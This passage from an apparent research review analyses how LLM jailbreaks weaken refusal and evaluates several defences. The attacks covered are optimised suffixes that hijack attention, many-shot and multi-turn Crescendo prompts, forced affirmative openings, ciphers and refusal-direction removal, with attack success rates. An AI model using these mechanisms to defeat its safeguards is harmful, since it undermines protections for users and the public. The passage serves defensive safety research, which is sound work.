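The training data had to include harmful requests for the defence to work. When Wolf and colleagues trained the model on benign prompts alone, the search still succeeded 31.5% of the time, and the probe classified only 33% of the attacked requests as harmful. Yet this training had removed about three quarters of the final-layer distance between the activations of harmful requests divided differently and those of the same requests in their standard form. Most of the movement had therefore been irrelevant to refusal. Explaining jailbreaks by how far activations move can mislead, because a large shift may leave refusal intact, and the small part that disables refusal need not involve any change in the meaning of the text.

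## Do long contexts and distracting material weaken refusal?

A jailbreak can leave the wording of a request unchanged and surround it with other material, such as a meaningless suffix, a long document or many examples of compliance. According to the distraction account, this weakens refusal because the model attends less to the harmful words, though it still represents their meaning the same way. Alternatively, earlier text may change how the model represents the request itself, which would be drift across the context. The refusal signal at the start of the answer falls in both cases, so telling the two apart requires other evidence.

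### How added text dilutes a request

An attention head gives each token a score $s_i$ and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The share of attention that goes to the request is

$$p=\frac{\sum_{i\in\text{request}}e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_j}}$$

Every added token increases the denominator, so the request's share falls even if its own scores stay the same.

Suppose $e^{s}$ is 20 for each of ten request tokens and 1 for each of ten template tokens. The request then gets 200 ÷ 210, or 95%, of the attention. Adding 1,000 tokens with an $e^{s}$ of 1 cuts its share to 200 ÷ 1,210, or 17%, and adding just 20 tokens with an $e^{s}$ of 50 has the same effect. But if $e^{s}$ were 2,000 for each request token, the request would still get 95% after the 1,000 extra tokens. Length alone therefore has little effect on a head that responds strongly to harmful words, but even a short text can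 draw much of the attention away from the request if its tokens get high scores.

Position matters too, because only text placed before the request can also change the request's own activations. A suffix cannot cause drift there.

### Suffixes that draw attention away

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues studied one optimised suffix on Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the suffix, and with random suffixes of the same length. At the last token, activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction when the instructions ran alone or with a random suffix. The optimised suffix reduced the activations' alignment with that direction to about the level of harmless instructions.

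The researchers then looked at the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. With the optimised suffix, these heads contributed much less, and their attention moved from the instruction to the suffix. Random suffixes did not have this effect, so the added length cannot explain it.

Arditi and colleagues contrast their result with a 2023 finding by Zou and colleagues that suffixes did not significantly change a model's representation of harmfulness. Both results can be true if suffixes weaken the refusal signal but not the model's recognition of harm, as the distraction account predicts.

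*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* adds causal evidence, mainly from Gemma 2 2B. When the researchers stopped the template tokens from attending to the suffix in 1,000 successful suffix jailbreaks, the attacks consistently failed. Blocking attention from other tokens to the suffix only occasionally made them fail. In the reverse test, the researchers copied the attention output at the template tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

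These jailbreaks clearly depend on the information that template tokens get from the suffix, but the suffix may do more than draw attention away from the request. Blocking attention to the suffix removes its contribution and also shifts attention back to the request. A cleaner test would keep the attention weights unchanged and set only the suffix's contribution to zero. The request would still get little attention, so if refusal returned, the suffix must have been suppressing refusal directly.

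Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured the attention a request receives when a jailbreak surrounds it, as a fraction of what it receives alone. In Gemma 2 9B, the median across heads fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3 over the search for a 60-token suffix. The suffix stayed the same length throughout, so most of the total loss of attention came from its content.

They found the same pattern in three other models and two other attack types, evolved prompts and many-example prompts. For these attacks, they replaced part of the jailbreak text with placeholder characters. The more of the original text they kept, the less attention the request received and the more often the attack succeeded. But keeping more text also preserves everything else that makes the attack work, so the correlation does not show that the loss of attention caused the successes. The measurements also cover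 all attention heads, many of which may have nothing to do with refusal.

### Heads that continue text and heads that support refusal

Refusal can also fail without any loss of attention if other parts of the model promote compliance more strongly. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, studied this competition in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue text. They found the attention heads that most affected the model's output under the jailbreak, then switched them off one at a time. They called a head a safety head if the attack succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if the attack succeeded less often.

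Multiplying the output of three heads of either kind by five had opposite effects on the attack success rate in Llama 2:

| Benchmark | No edit | Safety heads amplified | Continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

The method guaranteed some of this agreement, because the researchers had classified the heads by their effect on the same jailbreak. A comparison with random heads is more convincing. Steering the output towards the safety heads and away from the continuation heads cut the attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 26% to 11% in Llama 2 and from 36% to 9% in Qwen. The same procedure with random heads cut it only to 24% and 30%. However, the researchers limited answers to 32 tokens, so some attacks counted as successes might have ended in refusal.

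Deng and colleagues also used Zhao and colleagues' reply inversion test, in which the correct answer to a harmful request is an affirmative word. Llama 2 identified 89.0% of harmful requests with its safety heads unchanged, 51.5% with them switched off, and 96.2% with them amplified. Qwen identified 97.1% with its safety heads on or off, but only 44.6% with them amplified. Deng and colleagues conclude that these heads mainly help Llama 2 recognize harm and help Qwen refuse.

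The Llama result is good evidence of recognition, since heads that only promoted refusal words would have made the affirmative answer less likely. It also complicates the distraction account, because if a suffix draws attention away from the safety heads' usual targets, Llama 2 may lose some of its recognition of harm, while Qwen may lose only the refusal that normally follows.

### The same request after many examples

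Many-example prompts place the added text before the request, so they could work through distraction, drift or both. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* argues for drift in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers applied PCA to the final-token activations of ordinary harmful and benign prompts to make a two-dimensional map. On this map, a fixed harmful request moved steadily away from the harmful side as examples were added, and after 16 examples it was entirely on the benign side.

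The paper's explanation is implicit fine-tuning, meaning that reading harmful examples changes the activations much as training on them would. For $N$ examples, the shift in the request's activation $Z(x)$ is approximately

$$\Delta Z(x)\approx-\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta Z(x)\,\nabla_\theta L_i$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights, $\eta$ is the training step size, and $L_i$ is the model's error in predicting the harmful answer in example $i$. Each term is the shift that would result from changing the weights to make that answer more likely.

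This derivation assumes the equivalence it is meant to establish, because it defines the new activation as the result of a training step and then calculates what that step would do. The formula also averages over the examples. If they all shift the activation in a similar direction, 16 examples produce about the same shift as one, unless $\eta$ grows with $N$. The formula alone therefore doesn't explain why the drift increases with more examples.

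The map is also consistent with distraction, since the final token would look less harmful if it received less information from the request. Hu and colleagues found a loss of attention under the same type of attack in the same two models. The movement may also reflect a fading refusal signal rather than a change in the request's meaning, because activations at the final token tend to follow the model's decision to refuse.

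The paper's remedy, SafeEnd, appends one fixed example after the user's request, consisting of another harmful request and a refusal. Across four attacks and two benchmarks, it cut average success from 76.7% to 2.8% in Llama and from 45.2% to 1.9% in Qwen. The position of the example mattered greatly. These are the success rates for Llama after 32 harmful examples:

| Position of the refusal example | HarmBench | AdvBench |
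|---|---|---|
| No refusal example | 63.5% | 74.8% |
| Start of the context | 58.0% | 69.0% |
| Among the harmful examples | 42.5% | 51.2% |
| After the request | 4.2% | 4.5% |

The paper describes the remedy as a correction to the request's activation. But an example placed after the request cannot change the activations at the request's tokens, only those at later tokens. If refusal returns, either the model still has access to some sign of harm after reading all the harmful examples, or it is copying the refusal it has just read.

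Copying is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the remedy barely changed how often Llama refused harmless questions in XSTest, a test of excessive caution (9.0% before and 9.2% after). A stricter control would put harmless questions after the same harmful examples, because those examples could themselves prompt a refusal. If the model still answered the harmless questions, that would be good evidence that the request's harmful meaning had survived the earlier context.

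### Drift over several turns

In a multi-turn jailbreak, the final message may contain no openly harmful words because its meaning depends on the earlier conversation. Distraction is a less natural explanation for these attacks, since there may be no plainly harmful request to overlook.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues studied five successful Crescendo conversations. They used Llama 3 8B and a version trained with circuit breakers, a method that disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful content. They kept the final harmful answer fixed and varied how many earlier turns they included in the context, so any change in the activations for that answer must have come from those turns.

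A small neural network classified each token in the answer as harmful or benign. As the researchers added earlier turns to the conversation, the share of tokens classified as harmful tended to fall, usually most sharply with the first added turn. Replacing the conversation with a direct harmful request consistently raised the share. Presenting the whole conversation as a single user message made almost no difference, so the effect did not depend on the model treating the earlier answers as its own. Hiding the earlier answers from the final answer raised the share in some cases and changed it little in others.

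This is clearer evidence of drift across the context than the many-example map, because the text being measured never changed. But the measurements come from the answer, so they do not show how the model represented the request before it complied. The classifier was trained only on single-turn exchanges, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it may have responded to some other difference between those exchanges and the long conversations. Measuring the same text after an unrelated conversation of the same length would help show whether the gradual build-up lowers the reading or whether any history does.

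### Does length alone weaken refusal?

Long contexts do little to weaken refusal in most models when the request is openly harmful. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) placed 100 such requests within unrelated text and tested 15 models. On average, 100% of the answers were safe without added text, 96% with a context of 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. Gemini 3 Flash was the main exception, falling to 72% and then 55%. If unrelated text easily diluted attention to harmful words, much larger drops should have been common. However, these requests were plainly worded, and a weaker signal of harm might be easier to dilute.

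Results are less consistent for agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added up to 200,000 random tokens to harmful tasks. GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the results section. Grok also stopped completing harmless tasks at that length, so the drop in refusals may have been part of a general breakdown.

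A rise in refusals is just as ambiguous. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused the increases they observed. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) supports that suspicion. It found that Claude Haiku refused no false-premise questions at 2,000 tokens but 89.6% of them at 128,000. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that refusals on safety grounds have different activation directions from refusals due to limited ability or unclear instructions. Projecting activations from long prompts onto these directions could help show which kind of refusal increased.

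Distractors can even make jailbreaks less effective. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added random documents or unrelated chat histories to jailbreak prompts from two safety benchmarks, StrongReject and HarmBench. The table gives refusal rates averaged over both:

| Model | No distractor | Random documents | Random chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 82.3% | 75.9% | 79.9% |
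| DeepSeek R1 | 38.7% | 37.6% | 43.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.1% | 49.0% | 43.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.0% | 43.0% | 57.5% |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the relative increases were 28.6% with documents and 13.3% with chat, or about 11 and 5 percentage points. Lee and colleagues suggest that distractors make signs of a jailbreak easier to detect. They found no general rise in refusals of harmless questions, which counts against the explanation that the model simply became more cautious. But distractors might also dilute the jailbreak's persuasive text, so that it influences the model less. This is consistent with the distraction account, because added material can take attention away from an attack as well as from a request.

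The task that the added material gives the model may matter more than the material's length, as with the harmless writing tasks in Ball and colleagues' distractor jailbreaks. The model can also produce this material itself. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* that long harmless reasoning can weaken the refusal signal.

### A test that would separate dilution from drift

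Two edits would distinguish the explanations for many-example jailbreaks. One would restore attention to the request but leave the request's activations as the examples had changed them. The other would keep attention reduced but replace those activations with the ones from the request given without examples.

| Edit during the jailbreak | If dilution is the cause | If drift is the cause |
|---|---|---|
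| Restore only the attention to the request | Refusal returns | The model still complies |
| Restore only the request's activations | The model still complies | Refusal returns |

If neither edit worked, competition from continuation heads would become a more likely explanation. The first edit would have to cover attention between the request's tokens as well as attention from the start of the answer. Otherwise, the examples could dilute the request while the model was still processing it, and the resulting change in activations would look like drift. Both edits would also need a control with harmless requests after the same examples, in case the edits made the model refuse everything.

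None of these studies edits both attention and the request's activations. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* intervenes on attention, but only for suffixes. For many-example jailbreaks, Hu and colleagues measured attention, and *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* measured movement at the final token. Neither study held attention fixed while changing the request's activations, or the reverse, so the drift at the final token could still result from attention dilution.

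## Does recognition of harm return while the answer is being written?

Most of the measurements so far stop at the end of the prompt. Once the model begins to answer, its own words join the context and may show the harmful purpose more clearly than the request did, so the model might detect harm in the answer that it did not detect in the request. For example, a rewritten request for a phishing email can look like an ordinary writing task, but the finished email includes a line asking for the reader's password.

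Tokens in the answer cannot change the model's activations at the request, because attention runs only backwards. But each new token can draw on both the request and the answer so far, so a high harm reading during the answer could come from recognising harm in the request or in the model's own output. Most experiments measure a mixture of the two.

### Four directions instead of two

Chua and colleagues looked for a returning signal by adding two directions to the harmfulness and refusal directions they had measured in the prompt. For the answer, they averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of three kinds of text: harmful answers ($H$), refusals ($R$) and benign answers to harmless requests ($B$). The models normally refuse plain harmful requests, so the researchers obtained the harmful answers by removing the refusal direction. The two new directions are:

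$$v_{\text{harm}}^{\text{answer}}=\mathrm{normalise}(H-B),\qquad v_{\text{refusal}}^{\text{answer}}=\mathrm{normalise}(R-H)$$

They then measured successful jailbreaks of three types along all four directions. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Attack | Harm, prompt | Refusal, prompt | Harm, answer | Refusal, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | High | Low | High | High |
| Rewriting (PAIR) | Below zero | High | High | High |
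| Code | Near zero | Low | Moderate | Weak, negative in late layers |

The persona and rewriting attacks had opposite readings in the prompt, but in the answer both had readings like those of ordinary harmful answers. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while generating it, even if it failed to recognise the request as harmful. They use this to motivate a training method that links harm to refusal in both the prompt and the answer.

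The evidence for code attacks is weaker. Chua and colleagues describe a moderate return of the signal in some passages, but in others they group the code answers with benign ones. This may be because code answers can begin with a long stretch of programming. In an example from another study, the practical harmful content began only after about 187 tokens. Directions built from the first 32 tokens of ordinary answers may fit such text poorly.

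The pattern in the prompt is also less clear in Qwen 2.5 7B. Chua and colleagues describe a moderate to high harm reading for rewriting in one analysis and a negative reading in another. In Qwen's answers, the harm and refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.69 at layer 27, so they partly measure the same thing.

### Harm in the request or harm in the answer?

Even in Llama, the cosine similarity between the two answer directions, $H-B$ and $R-H$, was positive, at 0.45 in layer 12 and 0.27 in layer 27. Oddly, this means refusals extend further along the harm direction than harmful answers do.

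For example, suppose benign answers average (0, 0), harmful answers (1, 0) and refusals (1.3, 1). The harm direction is (1, 0), and its similarity to $R-H = (0.3, 1)$ is 0.29, close to Llama's value at layer 27. Yet refusals average 1.3 along the harm direction, which is higher than the average of 1 for harmful answers.

A sentence like "I cannot help with that request" contains no harmful instructions, so this direction cannot measure only the harm in the model's own words. It probably also responds to the harmful request, which precedes refusals and harmful answers but not benign ones. The high reading after a rewriting attack might therefore mean that the model recognized the request late. The Crescendo experiment by Bullwinkel and colleagues is consistent with this, since the same harmful answer read as more harmful after a direct request than after a gradual conversation.

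Two extra conditions would help separate these explanations. If a harmless answer placed after the jailbreak still read as harmful, the signal would be coming from the request. If a harmful answer placed after a harmless request read as harmful, the model would be recognising harm in the answer itself.

Whichever explanation is right, the returning signal is evidence that rewriting a request does not permanently remove its harmful meaning. The model kept enough of the content to write a harmful answer, and it represented that answer, or the request behind it, as harmful. But this does not establish that the prompt's activations already represented the harm. The model could have inferred it from its own text, in which case it had not represented the request as harmful at the point where refusal normally begins.

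Chua and colleagues also argue that the refusal signal in the answer comes too late to change what the model writes. Their measurements cannot confirm this, because they measured each type of answer at the token where its signal peaked. The peak shows how strong the signal became, but not how long it lasted or whether the same signal a few tokens earlier would have stopped the answer.

### Movement towards the harmful region

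*TrajGuard* follows the signal token by token. Its researchers used activations from 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious instructions to define a benign region and a harmful region. They left answers out, partly because models often refuse malicious questions. At each token $t$ of a new answer, the risk score is

$$\text{risk}_t=d_{\text{benign}}(h_t)-d_{\text{harmful}}(h_t)$$

where $d$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how widely each region spreads in different directions. An activation at a distance of 3 from the benign centre and 5 from the harmful one scores −2. If those distances later become 6 and 4, it scores 2.

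At the end of the prompt, jailbreak activations often overlapped with the benign region. As the models wrote their answers, the average activation moved towards the harmful region in all three models plotted. Vicuna 7B crossed the detection threshold almost immediately, while Llama 2 7B took more than 37 tokens. Detection usually took about 18 to 33 tokens, depending on the attack, but averaged 86 tokens for DeepInception, which uses nested fictions.

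The prompts may still have carried signs of harm despite the starting overlap, because a prompt can lie in the benign region on *TrajGuard*'s measure and differ from benign prompts in ways the measure misses. Liu and colleagues report that probes separated harmful from benign prompts with up to 99% accuracy before generation, including when the model went on to comply, though their training data make that figure hard to interpret.

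The later movement is also ambiguous, because readings on answer tokens depend heavily on the words at that position. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Alex Kwon, an independent researcher, measured a harm projection at the start of the answer to harmful requests. It was 2.80 without a forced opening, 0.22 with a forced affirmative opening, and −0.82 with a forced opening that introduced a fun fact. The words at the measured position were enough to change the reading, so the drop with the affirmative opening doesn't show that the opening suppressed the model's recognition of harm.

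*TrajGuard*'s false alarms suggest a similar problem. When the risk score stays high, the system sends the text so far to a language model to judge. In Vicuna 7B, this happened 0.06 times per query for everyday instructions but 0.47 times for XSTest questions, which sound harmful but are safe. Removing the judge raised the false positive rate on benign prompts by 18.4 percentage points. So some of the movement must reflect sensitive subject matter rather than recognition that the answer is harmful.

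The results for ciphers are more informative, because the request contains few recognisable words. Across four models, cipher attacks succeeded 29% of the time without a defence, 14% with *TrajGuard*, and 7% when the researchers replaced its judge with one trained on such attacks. The judge acts only after the activations trigger an alarm, so about three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded must have triggered it. *TrajGuard* attributes this to the model reconstructing the harmful meaning as it deciphers the request. That is plausible, but the test included no harmless requests in cipher, so the alarm may have responded partly to the encoding.

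### Why another study found the opposite

*Bleeding Pathways* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful and safe answers become harder to distinguish using a model's hidden states as generation progresses. If *TrajGuard*'s jailbreaks move steadily towards harm, they should instead become easier to distinguish from safe answers.

The 2025 version of the paper, *Align in Depth*, rewrote harmful requests as harmless ones with similar wording and applied the same jailbreak to both. This controls for the form of the attack, which *TrajGuard* does not. At the end of the prompt, linear probes on Llama 3 8B still distinguished the two kinds of request with about 80% accuracy, compared with nearly 100% for plain requests.

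The researchers then trained a new probe for each token position and layer of the answers. The probes' accuracy fell once the answers moved from their openings to practical steps. They interpret this as the model losing its ability to recognise harmful output.

Probe accuracy could also decline simply because answers vary more at later positions. In the examples from *Align in Depth*, answers begin by restating the task, so the harmful words of the request appear early and in similar places. Later, one answer may have a comma at the position where another names a tool. A probe trained on a single position then faces much more variation, even if each answer carries as much evidence of harm as before. The high accuracy near the beginning may also reflect recognition of the restated request rather than of anything the model has added.

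Both findings can be true, because *TrajGuard* plots average movement while *Align in Depth* measures how well individual answers can be separated. For example, the gap between the average harmful and benign readings could grow from 2 to 3 while the standard deviation within each group grows from 0.5 to 3. The two groups would then overlap far more, even though their averages are further apart.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, tested more directly whether the evidence disappears. They stopped answers at various points and inserted the template tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn. They then compared activations at these tokens with activations at the last word the model had written. The studies differ in what they compared and where they measured it:

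| Study | Comparison | Where measured | Change as the answer grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TrajGuard* | Jailbreak answers and ordinary benign answers | Generated tokens | Jailbreak answers move towards the harmful region |
| *Align in Depth* | Harmful and harmless requests under the same jailbreak | Generated tokens, with a new probe at each position | Harder to separate after the opening |
| *Any-Depth Alignment* | Harmful and benign conversations | Last generated token | Harder to separate |
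| *Any-Depth Alignment* | The same conversations | Inserted template tokens | Easier to separate |

The changes in the last two rows come from two-dimensional maps of Llama 3.1 8B, and such maps can distort distances. In a separate test across several model families, linear probes on the inserted tokens were more than 99.5% accurate and consistently outperformed probes on the last generated token.

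Any sign of harm at the inserted tokens must have come from earlier text, so the evidence was still in the context even when the last word's activation did not show it. Activations at an ordinary word mostly help predict the next word, whereas safety training has taught the model to decide at the template tokens whether to refuse. The falling accuracy in *Align in Depth* is therefore weak evidence that the model can no longer recognize the harm.

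*Any-Depth Alignment* also provides some of the better evidence that models recognise harm in their own output. The request stays the same as the answer grows, so the probes' improvement at the inserted tokens must come from the added text. However, the harmful and benign conversations were not matched in topic or style, so a longer answer would also give the probes more differences unrelated to harm to use.

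Recognition of harm can affect behaviour. When models continued from the inserted tokens, most well-aligned ones refused more than 95% of the time, even after long harmful openings. Inserting the tokens interrupts the text, which might itself prompt refusals, but it rarely did so on benign tasks. The interruption seems to let the model respond to harm that it already represents.

### Forced openings, where the prompt reading cannot change

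Forced answer openings are the extreme case because they leave every activation in the prompt unchanged. Kwon tested whether those activations strongly represented harm. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a short affirmative opening reduced the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests from 100% to 3%. A harm probe at the last prompt token averaged 0.975 on the requests that succeeded with this opening, compared with 0.055 on benign requests. Three other small models showed the same pattern.

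With a less committal opening, the model refused 41 requests and complied with 29, and the harm score predicted which requests it refused somewhat better than chance (AUROC 0.63 to 0.72). Recognising harm in the request therefore seems to make refusal more likely, but a strong opening overrides this effect.

To find where the opening has its effect, Kwon added the harm direction at different positions in a window made up of the forced words and the next 18 tokens:

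| Where the direction was added | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Onset token only | 9% |
| First half of the window | 42% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole window | 41% |

Editing the first half of the window worked as well as editing all of it, while editing the second half did almost nothing. Strengthening the harm signal only in the tokens that the model wrote itself restored at most 3% of refusals, so the edit must include the forced words at the opening to be effective here.

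These partial effects are more credible than Kwon's result, which fully restored refusal by replacing the whole activation, because replacing it with a benign average worked just as well as using a harmful one. Adding only the harm direction passed a stricter control, a comparison with random directions of the same length. In a test on 100 requests, the harm direction restored 48% of refusals and the random directions restored 14%. Adding the harm direction also made the model refuse 12% of benign requests.

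A richer edit worked better, raising refusal to 74%. Kwon calculated the average difference between the model's activations when it refused and when it complied after a forced opening, then added it to the activations during the first half of new answers. A random vector of the same length had no effect. A single harm direction evidently captures only part of what separates a refusing model from a complying one.

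### Suppressed refusal or ordinary continuation?

A forced opening could work by suppressing the refusal mechanism, or the model may just be continuing the preceding text. To find out, Kwon stopped the first few generated tokens from attending to the opening. The refusal rate rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of answers with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt gave a refusal rate of 1%. The opening therefore keeps influencing the answer after the model has started writing.

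Kwon then repeated the experiment on the model's base version, which has had no safety training and so has no trained refusal to suppress. Blocking attention to the opening reduced harmful content from 64% to 25%, while the control left it at 64%. A base model with 7 billion parameters gave similar results. The opening seems to work mainly by making a matching continuation more likely, as any text does.

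Safety training still had an effect once the opening lost its influence. Refusal words received about eight times as much of the freed probability in the chat model as in the base model. Kwon interprets refusal as the chat model's fallback, and leaves open whether the opening had also been actively suppressing it.

*Align in Depth* supports the continuation account with a different measurement, which is how unexpected each token of a ready-made harmful answer was to several models. The first token was by far the most unexpected, and the rest were much more predictable once it was in place. From the second token to the eighth, the harmful text was about as predictable to the chat version of Llama 3 8B as to the base version, and sometimes more predictable. Safety training had apparently done little to make the chat version less likely to continue a harmful answer that had already begun.

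This may also explain why the harm signal that returned under persona and rewriting attacks did not stop the answer. By the time the model has written enough to reveal the harm, its earlier words already make it more likely to continue complying. But the model wrote its own opening in those attacks, whereas Kwon tested supplied openings, mostly in very small models. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, the supplied opening was less effective, and blocking attention to it did not clearly restore refusals.

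## Do defences built on these accounts work?

Each account of jailbreaks suggests a different defence. If a model recognises harm without acting on it, developers can read that recognition directly or train the model to act on it. If attacks suppress a single refusal signal, the model needs other signals that can trigger refusal. When such a defence fails, the attacks that still succeed can show what the account leaves out. Success is weaker evidence about the account, because a defence can work for unrelated reasons. For example, Wolf and colleagues' consistency training restored refusal without assuming anything about what had happened to the harm signal. Defences also need testing on harmless requests, since edits that repaired the refusal signal made some models refuse those too.

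### Reading the harm signal directly

Latent Guard, the classifier from Zhao and colleagues, is the most direct application of unenforced recognition. If it classifies a request as harmful, the system can cut off the answer even if the model was about to comply. On persuasion prompts in Qwen2, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. This result fits unenforced recognition because the prompts had already jailbroken the model.

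The gap between the two guards is less informative. Llama Guard was trained separately and uses its own definition of unsafe content, so its low score may reflect a weakness with persuasive text rather than a special strength in Qwen2's activations. Across the other attack types, Zhao and colleagues describe Latent Guard as comparable to Llama Guard or better. Latent Guard also did well on harmless instructions that the model had wrongly refused, so it does not just flag whatever the model refuses. The published comparison has no category for harmless requests in persuasive wording, which would show whether Latent Guard responds to the harm or to the persuasion.

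### Training harm and refusal to rise together

Latent Guard leaves the model's behaviour alone and adds a check from outside. HARC, the training method that Chua and colleagues built on their four directions, tries to make the model itself act on what it recognises. For a harmful prompt, let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the activation at the request end and the harmfulness direction, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ the similarity between the activation at the answer start and the refusal direction. The loss is

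$$L_{\text{harmful}}=\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

with $m$ = 0.5. Each reading adds a penalty until it reaches 0.5. A persona prompt with a harm reading of 0.5 and a refusal reading of 0.1, for example, would have a loss of 0 + 0.4, and training would push only the refusal reading up. For harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive reading. HARC applies the same kind of loss to the first 32 tokens of the answer, trains the model on refusal texts, and penalises changes to its answers on harmless prompts.

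Each term in the formula can reach zero separately, so the formula does not tie one reading to the other, and any coupling has to emerge from training. Some coupling did emerge, as the harmfulness and refusal directions became more similar in the trained layers and the layers after them.

Chua and colleagues tested HARC against rewriting, persuasion, nested fiction and code attacks. Their measure is the average of a judge's scores from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, though they call it an attack success rate. The average fell 4.67-fold in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.75-fold in Qwen 2.5 7B. They also report refusal rates on XSTest and CoCoNot, two sets of questions that a model should answer.

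| Model | Attack score, before → after | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.430 → 0.092 | 10.9% → 3.5% | 7.4% → 8.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.632 → 0.133 | 9.1% → 2.6% | 9.4% → 4.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.618 → 0.064 | 4.8% → 6.5% | 2.0% → 7.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.523 → 0.148 | 0.4% → 3.5% | 2.7% → 14.8% |

In the smaller models, HARC made jailbreaks much less harmful and mostly reduced needless refusals. In the larger ones, needless refusals rose on both sets of harmless questions, most of all in Qwen 2.5 72B. The refusal columns matter because a rival method, RepBend, achieved an even lower attack score than HARC in Qwen 2.5 7B (0.019) but refused every question in both sets.

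How much of this is due to linking harm with refusal? Chua and colleagues trained versions with parts of the loss missing and tested them on three of the attacks:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, attack score | Qwen 2.5 7B, attack score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.631 |
| Refusal texts and protection of harmless answers | 0.233 | 0.400 |
| The same, plus the prompt loss | 0.120 | 0.147 |
| The same, plus the answer loss | 0.113 | 0.217 |
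| All parts | 0.120 | 0.173 |

Ordinary refusal training, which uses neither direction, achieves about 70% of the full reduction in Llama and half of it in Qwen. Using the directions does improve the defence, but by less than one might infer from the headline figures.

The ablation also contradicts part of Chua and colleagues' reasoning for HARC, that the prompt loss cannot be enough because attacks such as rewriting can hide the harm until the answer. The prompt loss alone cut the score for rewriting to 0.08 in both models, lower than the answer loss alone did. After training on plain harmful requests, the models already registered the harm in rewritten ones while processing the prompt.

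Persona prompts would have been the best test, because they are the clearest case of a model recognising harmful intent but not refusing. After training, they did move into the region of plain harmful requests, but the behavioural tests did not include them.

The defence failed mainly on code attacks, whose score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.417 to 0.340 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Chua and colleagues explain that code prompts lie nearly at right angles to both directions, which leaves the loss almost nothing to amplify. That explanation doesn't follow from the formula, because a cosine changes fastest when two vectors are at right angles. Training also used none of the attack prompts from the tests, and code may resemble the plain harmful requests least. The failure is consistent with code prompts lacking a harm signal, but it doesn't establish that they lack one.

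### Refusing without the usual refusal direction

The next two defences start from the claim that jailbreaks suppress refusal. If so, removing the refusal direction during training should prepare a model for many attacks at once, including ones it has never seen. Xie and colleagues tried this in September 2025 with a method called DeepRefusal. They computed one refusal direction $\hat r$ in advance, then trained the model to refuse while removing that direction at random:

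$$h' = h - Q\,M\,(\hat r\cdot h)\,\hat r$$

$Q$ is 1 for a randomly chosen half of the layers and 0 for the rest, and $M$ is set the same way for tokens. The direction is removed from an activation only when both are 1, about a quarter of the time. The training data also included harmful answers that switch to a refusal after 20 to 25 tokens.

DeepRefusal cut attack success by about 95% across Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. The Llama 3 8B results are more useful because Xie and colleagues also tested each half of the method separately on that model. The table gives attack success rates.

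| Training | Code | Optimised suffix | Refusal direction removed | Forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples only | 58.8% | 62.0% | 83.5% | 82.7% |
| With harmful openings | 46.7% | 50.0% | 77.7% | 3.0% |
| With direction removal | 5.2% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
| With both | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

Training a model to refuse without its usual refusal direction did not protect it against forced openings, and it still continued the harmful text. Training on harmful openings gave almost no protection against direction removal, so the two weaknesses are evidently separate. The first result supports Kwon's finding that a forced opening works mainly by leading the model to write a matching continuation.

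Defending against optimised suffixes required both kinds of training. That makes sense if the suffixes suppress refusal and also make a compliant opening more likely, which is the goal of the suffix search. Code attacks responded mostly to direction removal, so in Llama 3 they probably depend on a weak refusal signal, whether or not the model still recognises the harm. In Mistral, however, code attacks still succeeded 73.5% of the time after the full training, down from 86.5%, so the same explanation may not hold for every model.

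Needless refusals also increased with the rate of removal. In Llama 3 8B, they rose from 20% with no removal to 28.5% at the chosen rate and 49.5% when Xie and colleagues removed the direction everywhere. Some of the protection at high rates may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse.

### Several refusal directions instead of one

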